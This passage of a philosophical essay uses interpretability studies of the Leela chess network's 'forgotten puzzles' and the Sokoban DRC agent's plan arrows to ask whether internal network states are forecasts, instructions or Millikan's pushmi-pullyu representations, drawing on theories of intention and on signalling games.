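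The two readings differ in what should happen if time runs out. Running out of time to think does not make a person jump if they are only considering it. The Sokoban agent, however, seems to act on whatever arrows it has at that point. In the long corridor levels, an agent without enough thinking time usually makes the greedy push that its early arrows show. In another level, the agent set off along one path, then turned back and took an equally good one. This suggests that it was already following a plan that the network had not yet settled on.

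Jeannerod proposed that the brain blocks imagined movements from being carried out. Researchers have not found a similar block in the DRC that stops unsettled arrows from influencing the agent. The same kernels pass information from the box arrows to the agent's channels before and after the choice. This makes the losing arrows more like provisional instructions than possibilities that the network only represents.

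The idea of considering an option is a better fit for Leela's rejected lines. The network outputs its move only at the end of the forward pass. A state that represents the follow-up to a different first move can be a true conditional even if Leela doesn't play that move, so it doesn't have to be withdrawn.

An experimenter could test the difference more directly in the Sokoban network by placing the agent beside a box with two open routes and removing the kernels that make the arrows compete. If the agent pushes the box along either route, the unsettled arrows already work as instructions. If both arrows are strong but the agent does not push the box, something else must turn an option into a plan.

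## When the represented move is not made, is the state wrong or the action?

When a network's internal state corresponds to one move and the network makes another, we can apply the test that separates a shopping list from a record. The state was false if it described what the network would do, but if it directed the network to make the first move, the mistake was in the action.

Sometimes neither the state nor the action is wrong. A conditional about what would follow a move stays true if the move is not made, and a network does not disobey an instruction that has lapsed or been replaced. The test also needs a standard for what the network should have done, because a mismatch between state and action does not by itself show which should change. Leela's training provides such a standard, and there are thousands of mismatches to test.

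### Moves that lead in the middle and lose at the end

Sandmann and colleagues found these cases with the logit lens described earlier. They treated its readout after each layer as a chess player and held a tournament among these players. The player that used only the network's input had a rating of 351. Ratings rose to about 1,000 by layer 5, barely changed until layer 10, and then climbed to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

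The layers do not move steadily towards the final answer. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the readout first ranks queen moves highest, then captures. The winning knight sacrifice takes the lead after layer 6, but loses it for two layers to a check that gives away the queen, and again after layer 12 to a quiet rook move. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, a middle layer's ranking of the moves was almost unrelated to the final ranking until about layer 12. Yet the middle layers' probabilities were about as concentrated on a few moves as the final ones. A middle layer's top move would therefore be a very poor forecast of Leela's own output.

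Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the output. They found 8,648 such puzzles after applying the same filters as for the solved puzzles. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela would probably have completed these lines if it had started them.

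In the main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. This capture is the top move in the readout after every layer except the last. The readout gives it 46% after layer 0, 88% after layer 12 and 31% after layer 13. In Leela's output it gets 6% and ranks below a queen retreat to c8, which loses.

This example is fairly typical of the forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3%. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two, like the example.

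### Did look-ahead find the move?

A middle layer might favour the right move only because it is a capture. The early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions are captures. In the example, the queen capture is already the top move after layer 0, long before the mechanism that carries information back from the 3rd move operates.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the original look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The probe identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on them. Of the forgotten puzzles, 5,597 were suitable for patching. In 85.9% of these, patching the 3rd move's landing square reduced the odds of the winning move by a larger amount than 95% of patches at random squares did. In 61.6% of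 cases, the link in head L12H12 from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's mattered more than all the head's other links together.

In the example, cutting that one link lowers the winning move's probability from 6% to 1%. So the information about the mate still makes the queen capture more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it. "Forgotten" is a slightly misleading name for this, since the information has been outweighed rather than lost.

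The evidence is weaker that look-ahead made the winning move rank first. In the cutting experiments described earlier, the right move usually still led at the second-to-last layer with the main links cut. The look-ahead information may have travelled by other routes, but some of these moves may have led only because they were captures or checks.

The reversal happens late. After layer 13, the winning move leads in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The last layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. The winning move leads in 63.4% of the puzzles after the attention step but in none at the end, so most of them must lose it in the feed-forward step.

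### A preference for safe play

Sacrifices that give way to quiet moves suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that Leela had learned to play safe. They measured this with Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. Its rules score features such as king safety and threats separately. For a feature with score *c*, a layer's preference on a board *b* is the average change its moves would produce:

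Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) · [*c*(*b*·*m*) − *c*(*b*)],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability the layer's readout gives to move *m*. On ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Their preference for moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king declined.

To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers steered against it. For each feature they calculated the direction *v* in which a change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that feature. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions and added a multiple of it to the activations at all 64 squares:

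*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *n* · *v*.

Here *v* has length 1, *n* is the average size of the activations at that layer, and a negative *α* pushes against the preference. The best setting, *α* = −0.5 after layer 13, made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also in the general set. Random directions of the same length had much less effect.

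The edit does more than recover solutions that a middle layer had already found. With it, Leela solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not previously solved at any layer. The edit seems to make Leela play more aggressively in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them require a sacrifice.

Steering might also work by promoting captures and checks, regardless of their risk. Sandmann and colleagues found that features that distinguish such moves more clearly tended to steer somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of their four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts.

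The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain how the network implements its preference for safety. It reports forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but causal experiments on only one network. Stockfish's features are stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and they score only the position right after a move.

### What Leela should have played

Leela's policy learned to match a search, so its output could be right by that standard even if it loses the game. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search used in Leela's training, with its original settings, on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the winning move, which Leela drops.

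They most likely never came up. A preference for safe moves is sensible in ordinary positions, and even on puzzles the last layer usually helps. The final policy was closer to the search's choice than the policy after layer 13 on more than 90% of the solved puzzles, while layer 13 was closer on 77.5% of the forgotten ones. The second figure is biased towards layer 13, because the researchers selected the forgotten puzzles for having a wrong final answer. The search's preference for the winning move is stronger evidence, because the search starts from the final policy's probabilities, which favour a different move.

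The search program corrects most of these mistakes. The full engine solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine up to 8 positions and 99.1% when it can examine up to 2,048. Someone who watched only the engine's games would rarely notice that the policy had preferred another move.

### Three readings of a forgotten puzzle

The output is therefore wrong by the standard used to train the policy. We can now compare this result with the forecast, conditional and directive readings of the state at the 3rd move's landing square.

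| Reading of the state | Its status in a forgotten puzzle | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: the piece will land here on the 3rd move | false | in the state |
| Conditional: if the line starts, this follow-up is strong | true | in the output, which gives it too little weight |
| Instruction: play the first move of this line | not obeyed | in the output |

The action is wrong here, but reading the state as a forecast places the error in the state. Correcting the forecast would mean deleting the network's information about the mate. The state would then match the output, but Leela would still lose.

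When Leela chooses its move in the forgotten puzzles, its value head does not rate the position as won. On average it gives 21.6% to a win and 36.3% to a loss, compared with 63.0% for a win on solved puzzles. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. But Sandmann and colleagues got these figures by running the network again on the board after each move, so they don't show that the value head favored the correct move when Leela chose. In the example with the queen, the chance of a win is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it.

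The researchers explain the low estimate by relating it to what the policy does. If *V*(*b*) is the player's chance of winning from board *b*, and the player always draws moves from the policy, then

*V*(*b*) = Σ *p*(*m*) · *V*(*b*·*m*).

The right-hand side averages the chances after each legal move, from the same player's point of view. On the forgotten puzzles, this average is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the winning move, to which the policy still assigns a small probability.

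The value head's prediction is further evidence against the forecast reading. The value head learned to predict game results, and its prediction fits the moves Leela's policy favours rather than the line the probe finds. If the state at the landing square were also a forecast of Leela's play, the network would contain two conflicting forecasts, and the value head would rely very little on the more specific one.

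The value head's estimate of 21.6% may be a mistake, though. The value head was trained on games that Leela played with search, which would nearly always find the winning move. The estimate is much too low for such a game, but reasonable for how the policy would do without search.

It is harder to decide whether the state is a true conditional or a disobeyed instruction, because both readings place the error in the output. The steering experiment helps a little. An edit after layer 13 cannot change what earlier layers have computed, so the state at the landing square after layer 10 is the same with and without it. The edit reduces the weight on safety, and the same state then contributes to a different choice. A belief can similarly lead to a different choice when a person's desires change. But an overridden instruction would also take effect once the stronger instruction was weakened, much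 as bees might follow a dance they had ignored if it no longer pointed to water.

The conditional reading matches what the probe detects, which is the follow-up and not the first move. If the state were an instruction, it would have to specify the first move, but the same follow-up can support different first moves on different boards. A chess player who notices a mating line and chooses a solid move instead has given a good reason too little weight, not disobeyed an instruction. That is also the best description of most forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead is present.

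### Plans that the Sokoban agent drops

Unlike Leela, which cannot repair a mismatch after it outputs a move, the Sokoban network can, because its arrows persist from one step to the next and can change before the agent reaches the box.

Bush and colleagues show several cases in which the represented plan changes. In one level, the arrows first mark an appealing route for a box, but that route is blocked and a longer one replaces it. In another, the arrows lead the leftmost box to one target and later to a different one. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the box probe first shows the fourth box going down and right, but the agent eventually pushes it another way. They call the abandoned route a plausible alternative.

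These early arrows were false if they were predictions, and the network corrected them, but they pose no problem if they were instructions, because the network dropped them before it could act against them.

Whether arrows are predictions, instructions or both, deleting one that runs into a wall corrects a mistake. But an arrow for a workable route might well have come true if the network had kept it, so deleting it is what made it false. By contrast, deleting "rain" from a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If such an arrow is a forecast, it helps to make itself true, and there must be some reason to delete it other than its being false.

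When Bush and colleagues edited the agent's internal state to steer it along the longer of two routes, the arrows matched its behaviour. The state was true as a forecast and was carried out as an instruction, yet the plan was worse than the one the agent would have followed without the edit. The state would have been false only as an evaluation, such as "this is the best way to go". So the state or the action can still be wrong when the two match.

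Taufeeque and colleagues report that if they had written in a poor plan, then once the edit stopped, the network in most cases formed a better plan while playing and followed that instead. In those cases the network changed the edited arrow rather than making the agent's behaviour match it.

The correction doesn't show that the arrow was a description, because people correct instructions as well as descriptions. If a stranger adds eggs to a shopping list, the shopper may cross them out because nobody at home needs eggs, without looking in the bag. The network's correction was similar. It came before the push, so there was no outcome yet that the arrow could fail to match. The network could instead use the board, which shows where the boxes and targets are and therefore which routes are worth taking.

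The network may also have returned to the better plan without re-evaluating the routes. The edit changed only one square, so once it stopped, the neighbouring arrows could have restored the old route through the same kernels that normally extend it. An experimenter could test this by replacing a whole route with an inferior one, stopping the edit, and checking whether the better route still comes back.

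A more direct fault test would interfere with the agent's behaviour and leave the arrows alone. Suppose the arrows mark a box as going right, and an experimenter makes the agent walk away from the box for several steps. If the arrows are only forecasts that track what the agent is doing, they should weaken or change during the detour. If they are instructions, they should stay the same, and the agent should come back and push the box right. The pacing experiment described earlier comes close to this. After the researchers made the agent stand still instead of walking in a circle, it usually followed the same path as before. This is expected if the plan lasted through the interruption, but the network could also have worked out the same path again.

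### Can one intend to do something without believing that one will?

Philosophers disagree about where the fault lies even when a person fails to do what she intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention treats the relation between intention and belief as one of the main points on which theories differ. If intending to act involves believing that one will, a person who doesn't do what she intended always had a false belief. Otherwise, she may have made no mistake about the facts.

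In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark distinguishes three positions. Cognitivists such as David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do. Non-cognitivists such as Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul hold that it is a different kind of attitude, closer to desire, and that a person can intend to do something without believing that they will. Between them are "weak cognitivists", who hold that anyone who intends to act believes that they will, but that this belief is not the intention itself. Sarah Paul counts Paul Grice among the weak cognitivists. In Grice's version, the person infers the belief. Roughly, she wills to do something and concludes that she will do it because she wills it. Clark defends a version without the inference.

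Suppose a woman intends to go shopping on Friday, doesn't change her mind, and forgets to go. According to Velleman, her intention was a false belief, which she could have made true by going. He thinks such beliefs differ from ordinary ones because they help bring about what they predict, through a person's desire to act as she expects to. According to Grice, her will was unfulfilled and the belief she based on it was also false. According to Bratman, her intention was unfulfilled, and she had a false belief only if she also expected to go.

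Bratman supports his view with cases in which someone seems clearly to intend something without believing that he will do it. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, mentions two. In the first, a man intends to move a heavy fallen tree from his driveway but isn't sure that he can. In the second, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he is absent-minded and may cycle past. If he does, Bratman can say that he failed to carry out his intention and had been right not to count on stopping.

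A cognitivist could answer that such a man intends only to try, or that intending requires only some degree of confidence. The second answer suits the networks better, because their states also come in degrees. But the less confidence intending requires, the less clearly a failure shows that the person had a false belief.

Holton raises two problems for Bratman. First, intentions help people coordinate, and it is not obvious how they could if people did not generally believe they would do what they intend. Second, it is unclear why a person's intentions should have to be consistent. A cognitivist can explain this easily, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Bratman has to find a practical explanation, for example that a person cannot carry out plans that conflict.

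Consistency in the Sokoban network can be explained in either way. When the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target, its arrows can be read as two forecasts that cannot both come true or as two instructions that it cannot carry out together. The same is true of "right" and "down" arrows for the next push from one square. The network suppresses one of these two arrows, but that does not settle whether arrows are more like Velleman's intentions or Bratman's.

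The dispute has limited relevance to Leela's forgotten puzzles, because all three positions are about intentions, and an intention settles what a person is going to do. The changes from layer to layer show that nothing in a middle layer settles what Leela will play. A better comparison is akrasia, which the encyclopedia discusses under the relation between intention and evaluation. In akrasia, someone judges one action to be best but does another. This comparison also goes too far in most cases, because the value head does not evaluate these positions as won when Leela selects its move. The network contains a good reason for the winning move, but researchers have not found an overall judgement in favour of that move that the output contradicts.

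The settled arrows in Sokoban are closer to intentions. An arrow might guide the agent to a box while no other part of the network depends on the push. If the push then fails to happen, only the action is at fault, a possibility that Bratman's view allows and Velleman's rules out. But if the network has already arranged other boxes around that push, or estimated its reward assuming the push would happen, it has also relied on a false assumption.

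## Are plan states in these agents pushmi-pullyu representations?

If the Sokoban network relies on a planned push both when it acts and when it estimates its reward, it could use one state for both purposes or a separate state for each. Only a state used for both could be a PPR, so the first test is whether the same activations have both roles.

### One state or two?

In the DRC, the action and the value estimate come from the same small output network, which, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, takes as input the last layer's hidden state after the final update. The two outputs may still depend on different channels. The action depends on the pooled next-action channels, which mark a single step. If the value head counts the squares on the remaining route, as they suppose, it must also use channels that mark the whole route.

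The arrows further back are a better candidate for a single state. A box arrow shapes the agent's route, which determines the next step, and the route's length would also determine the value estimate. Researchers have confirmed the link to the action by changing arrows, but the evidence for the link to the value estimate is still only correlational.

Leela's state about the rook on h4 also contributes to two outputs, since Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the value network as well as the policy. Cruz found that probes for later moves become more accurate through the layers, then much less accurate at the last one. He suggests that the policy and value heads make little use of later moves and rely more on the next move. The state's contribution is therefore indirect, and the layers in between must turn the information about the rook into support for the knight move. Both outputs benefit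 from the state in the same way, as information about what the position offers, so contributing to both does not give it a second role.

Cruz could read the opponent's reply from the network but could not show that the network uses it, so it is unclear whether the state about the reply has any role. He notes that patching can miss effects spread over several components.

### Results and success

The box arrow and the rook state meet the conditions on use and training reasonably well. Interventions show that the networks use them, and both plausibly persist because they helped in training. Nobody has shown that the state about the reply meets either condition, and it could be a by-product of finding the follow-up.

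A PPR also has the function of bringing about a specific result. Box arrows have this function, since different arrows tend to produce different pushes. This is clearest for the 20 channels that each mark one direction of box movement. Another 29 path channels combine two or more directions, so activity in one of them alone does not specify a push.

The best argument that the rook state has a directive function comes from Millikan's account of perceived opportunities, which she counts as directives because they are useful only if the animal acts on them. A possible mate on h4 looks like such an opportunity. But what Leela stores at h4 is also useful when it doesn't lead to a sacrifice. On the altered board, where the h-file is blocked, it helps keep Leela from giving away a knight. It also helps the value head, which does not choose moves.

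A move on the board can direct Leela's opponent, but Leela's internal activations cannot, because the opponent has no access to them. Millikan regards moves in games as PPRs. In chess by post, a player makes a move by writing, for example, "I move my queen to Q5". This limits what may happen next and gives both players the right expectations. Leela's knight move similarly leaves Black with only one legal reply.

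The arrow may also describe something. On Millikan's theory, that would be whatever had to be true for pushing along the arrow to earn reward. The forecast reading seemed to fit settled arrows best, but this condition can't be that the agent would make the push, because the arrow brought the push about. Such pushes helped when the box could go on from there to a target, or could at least clear the way without ruining the level. So for the chain that produces the pushes, the arrow's descriptive content is roughly "the box can usefully go this way", and its directive content is "push the box this way".

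Either of these contents can fail without the other, as with the hen's call. If the agent follows an arrow and pushes a box into a corner, it fulfils the instruction, but the description is false. If an experimenter makes it push a box down from a square with a good "right" arrow, the description is true, but the agent doesn't fulfil the instruction.

One could object that an order to close a door also succeeds only if the door is open, yet hardly describes the door. The answer must come from how the network produces arrows. Much of that mechanism fits the arrows to the walls and targets, so matching the board seems to be part of its function. A critic could reply that a good commander also considers the terrain when giving orders, without describing it to the troops. The value head matters because it could use the arrow as information, which this reply does not cover.

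### Does anything use the description alone?

The value head does not affect the trained agent's moves, so if it uses the arrows, it uses them only as information. This might suggest that an arrow is a conjunction of a description and an instruction, and that the network can use the description separately.

Two of Millikan's examples show when a further use stops a representation from being a PPR. The nectar mark on a bee's map would no longer be one if the bee also used the nectar's location for something else, because the mark's description and instruction have different contents and the new use would separate them. An intention is still a PPR when someone plans around it, because its description and instruction have the same content, which the planning uses again.

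If the value head counts the squares on a planned route, its estimate is accurate only if the agent follows that route. The value head would then be using the arrow as a forecast with the same content as the instruction. Intentions work the same way, and this is compatible with the arrow being a PPR. The arrow would have two descriptive contents, "this way leads on" for the pushing chain and "the box will go this way" for the value head. Millikan already allows this for the chair's announcement that a meeting is adjourned, which has two truth conditions.

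If some part of the network used the information that a route leads on without any connection to taking that route, that would count against a PPR. The competition between routes suggests that the path channels do not separate this information from the instruction to take the route. An arrow's strength partly reflects how promising a route is, and it also determines how strongly the arrow influences the agent. When a workable route loses, its arrows disappear, and so does the information that the route works. A network that stored the description separately could drop the instruction and keep the information in case the other route became blocked. This network might do so in channels that nobody has interpreted, but researchers have not found any such record.

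### Is there a practical inference?

If the DRC had purely descriptive and purely directive states, it would need a practical inference to combine them. It seems to have what it needs for one. Eight of its channels mainly mark target locations, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent. Its extension kernels encode what a push does. One could describe how these work together as an inference: the target is there, the box is here, pushing right moves a box right, so push right.

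The network has activations that represent where the targets are, but researchers have not found a separate representation of the goal of putting boxes on them. The weights make routes grow towards targets on every level, so an experimenter would probably have to change the weights to get the agent to keep boxes away from targets. The target activations may therefore be PPRs themselves, like the nectar on the bee's map, since they describe where a target is and lead the network to send boxes there.

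The kernels work like rules that take the network from one arrow to the next, so they are not premises either. The network cannot store such a rule as a fact or apply it to a different kind of problem. A system with separate beliefs could use the fact that a target is there for many purposes, whereas this network uses its target marks to start and stop routes.

The planning process backtracks and chooses between routes, so it is much more like reasoning than like a chick's response to a call. The arrows can still be pushmi-pullyu representations, just as intentions can be when practical inference produces them. Once an arrow has settled, it guides action without first combining with a separate goal.

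One could test this by training an agent with an extra input that sets whether its goal is to push boxes onto targets or keep them off. The same target mark would then lead to opposite pushes depending on the goal, so it would be closer to a pure description. The arrows might remain PPRs, because the network would form them after taking the goal into account.

### Reports and commands in signalling games

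Signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, offer another way to tell descriptions from directives. In the simplest version, a sender observes which of two states holds and sends one of two messages. A receiver who sees only the message chooses one of two acts, and both players win if the act suits the state. When they coordinate perfectly, each message goes with exactly one state and one act, so it could equally be a report or a command. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes such meanings as apparent hybrids between assertions and directives, and credits Lewis with noticing this.

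Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) discusses "primitive content", a term from William Harms, who built on Millikan's theory. A signal has primitive content if it both tracks the environment and motivates behaviour. This is close to the content of a PPR, and even the simplest signalling game produces it, which fits Artiga's complaint that PPRs are too easy to find.

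Huttegger adds structure to the game by using Lewis's suggestion that a signal is a command if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not, and a report if it is the other way round. In one state of Huttegger's model, the players succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver performs the right act at once. In the other, they succeed only if the receiver deliberates. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for a leopard, they usually run up a tree immediately, so the call may be a command. When they hear the snake call, they stand up and look around before they decide what to do, which suggests a report.

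Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output as deliberation, so his criterion can apply to parts of a network. By the time a box arrow has settled, the network has already compared routes and later stages mainly work out how the agent should walk, so the arrow is more like a command. Before then, the network still has to choose, and the arrow is more like a report. In Leela, the layers that receive information from h4 still have to weigh it against other considerations, and in the forgotten puzzles they choose another move. The rook state is therefore also more like a report.

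Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, discusses two objections to this approach. Franke found it odd because linguists do not identify imperatives by finding out who deliberated. That is less of a problem for activations, which have no grammar to study instead. Kevin Zollman objected that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act, whereas a report should carry perfect information only about the state and a command only about the act.

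Zollman's own game from 2011 has one sender and two receivers, who must perform different acts. The state determines which receiver should perform which act. The sender can tell both receivers the state, and each then performs its own part. An observer who sees one of these messages learns the state but cannot tell which act will follow without knowing who received it. Alternatively, the sender can use two messages, one for each act, and send each receiver the message for the act it should perform. Each message then leads to the same act whoever receives it. An observer learns the act from a message, but not the state, because the sender uses both messages in both states.

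In Chen's game, a report and a command can have the same content. Each message has two parts, and in simulations players could learn to use one for the content and the other to mark whether that content is enough to act on. If it is not, the receiver must also check something the sender cannot see. But in 16 of the 24 ways to coordinate perfectly and stably, the parts do not separate these purposes, and one part has no fixed content by itself.

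The DRC's short-term and long-term channels present a similar case. Both can mark "right" at the same square, but the long-term arrow leads to a push only after an earlier box has gone. On Chen's criterion, the long-term arrow would be a report, because its content is not enough to act on. But it can just as naturally be read as a conditional instruction, to push right once the earlier box has gone, and the criterion cannot distinguish the two readings.

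Klein and Martínez (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply signalling games to signals inside a single organism. A burn and a sprain are very different causes of pain, but both call for protecting part of the body. A signal with varied causes and a uniform response looks more like a command than a report. By this standard, a box arrow also looks like a command, because very different boards can produce a "right" arrow at the same square, and all call for the same push.

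This result depends on how one groups the boards. If one groups together all boards on which the box can reach a target by going right, the arrow has a uniform cause as well as a uniform response, so it is a hybrid again. Choosing between the groupings requires an independent reason, such as the function of the mechanism that produces the arrow.

### A toy channel in bits

An invented example shows what measurements of information can and cannot establish. A network has a state *R* that is either "right" or "down", each half the time. Both routes work, but the right-hand one is shorter. The network estimates the remaining reward as high or low (*V*), and the agent then pushes the box right or down (*A*). The information that *R* and *A* share is

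I(*R*; *A*) = Σ P(*r*, *a*) log₂ [P(*r*, *a*) / (P(*r*) · P(*a*))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of values. If both pushes are equally common and the push matches the state with probability *p*, whichever value the state has, this becomes

I = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A perfect match gives 1 bit, a 90% match gives about 0.53 bits, and a 50% match gives none.

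If the state and the push always match in ordinary play, they share 1 bit of information whether the state causes the push or only predicts it. To find out which, an experimenter can set the state, *R*, by tossing a coin and then measure the shared information again.

| Role of *R* | Bits shared with the push | Bits shared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0 | 1 |
| Directive only | 1 | 0 |
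| Both at once | 1 | 1 |
| The directing one of two linked states | 1 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows are the same. To distinguish them, the experimenter would have to look for another state that changes the estimate but not the push.

The number of bits a state carries also does not show what the state is for. A heart's noise carries information about its pumping, but its function is not to inform anyone. The state in the third row counts as a forecast only if the network has this link because the link made the estimates more accurate in training.

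A test in the real Sokoban network would need levels with two workable routes of different lengths. The experimenter would pick one at random, write the whole route into the network, and record both the value estimate in the same step and the later pushes. Editing only one square would conflict with the squares around it. The value estimate should change to match the new route, and edits of the same size to unrelated channels should not have this effect. The experimenter would also need to edit the box arrows and the agent arrows separately, because the value head might read only one kind.

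The number of bits would be harder to interpret than in the toy example. Each square has one of five possible labels, which could carry up to 2.32 bits if all five were equally common. But if nine squares in ten were labelled "never" and the four directions shared the rest equally, even a perfect arrow would carry only about 0.67 bits per square on average.

For Leela, the corresponding experiment would patch the landing square of the 3rd move and record the policy and the value estimate together. It would also need a separate set of boards on which the opponent's best reply changes. Results on those boards could show whether Leela uses its information about the reply, which we need to know before asking what role that information plays.

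### Five answers compared

In the Sokoban network, box arrows are both forecasts and directives. As forecasts, they predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead and, once settled, follow the agent's eventual route even when a shorter one exists. They are directives because changing them often changes the pushes, through a mechanism that training shaped to move boxes. A mere forecast can cause what it predicts, but the arrows do so regularly and as part of their function.

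Leela's rook state is poorly described as a forecast, because it is useful even if nobody plays the line. The first answer still fits Leela best if we widen it from forecasts to descriptions in general. The rook state works as a conditional that can count for or against several first moves, and researchers have not found that it directs the later rook move.

The arrows could be purely directives. This reading relies only on what interventions have established, and it explains why the network deletes a workable route once it has selected another. On this view, the walls and targets are just information the network uses to form an instruction. This is a serious alternative to the PPR reading, and it would be the better one if the value estimate turned out not to depend on the arrows. It works badly for Leela, because the same follow-up can support different first moves.

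The case for pushmi-pullyu representations (PPRs) is strongest for settled box arrows. Their producer fits them to the board, their consumer turns them into pushes, and an arrow's strength both reflects how promising the route is and influences what the agent does, without needing a separate goal. The argument is weaker when it infers that the arrow describes the route as working because the push helps only if the route works. Someone who rejects Millikan's way of deriving content from success could accept every experimental result and still reject this inference. The comparison with intentions is less secure, since it requires the value head, or some other part of the network, to rely on the push as a future fact.

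Arrows that have not yet settled are closer to Millikan's perceived opportunities. They mark ways a box might go, and they can already influence the agent if it has to act early. Millikan would probably count them as PPRs. It is less clear whether they meet the stricter conditions, because two arrows on the same square may push the network towards different results, and some arrows mark routes that the network has not yet found to be blocked.

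The main reason to think the DRC has two linked states is that it has plenty of room for them. Millikan argues that a second copy of an intention would waste space, but the trained network still has three to six box channels for each direction, so her argument is weak here. The published intervention results are also for groups of channels, so they don't show whether any single channel has both roles. The box arrows could do most of the directing while the agent arrows provide input to the value head, which seems to track the squares the agent will still cross.

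This division would not be clean, because the agent arrows also guide the agent when it is not pushing a box. Since the box arrows influence the agent arrows, changing a box arrow should also change the value estimate indirectly. Supporting the two-state answer therefore requires a case in which one role changes and the other does not, in addition to evidence of separate channels.

Finally, these states might have no determinate content. For settled arrows, this conclusion is premature. In most levels the agent wins by a good route, so "this way leads on", "the box will go this way" and "push the box this way" fit equally well, and we can use the kernels to explain the next activation without mentioning content. But the three readings no longer fit equally well when the agent pushes a box into a corner or an experimenter interferes, and the history of training gives reasons to prefer some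 of them. For Leela's state about the opponent's reply, indeterminate content is the most reasonable answer at present, because the evidence fits a forecast, an evaluation, a supposition or even a state that the network never uses.

If Artiga is right that Millikan's theory makes every representation a PPR, the rook state is one too, so calling the arrow a PPR does not distinguish it from the rook state. A positive result in the proposed experiment would still show that one change to the arrows alters both the agent's actions and the network's reward estimate. If separate states guided action and predicted reward, an edit could send the agent along a long route while the value head continued to estimate the reward for the short one.

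Artiga's alternative, the Simple Account, gives basic representations only descriptive content. The arrow would then describe a route as leading on, and the push would be what the network does with that information. Artiga still accepts that Kim Sterelny's distinction between "coupled" and "decoupled" representations matters in many respects. A coupled representation is tightly connected to one response, while a decoupled one can contribute to many actions. A settled box arrow is tightly coupled to a push, but the rook state is only loosely coupled to any one move.
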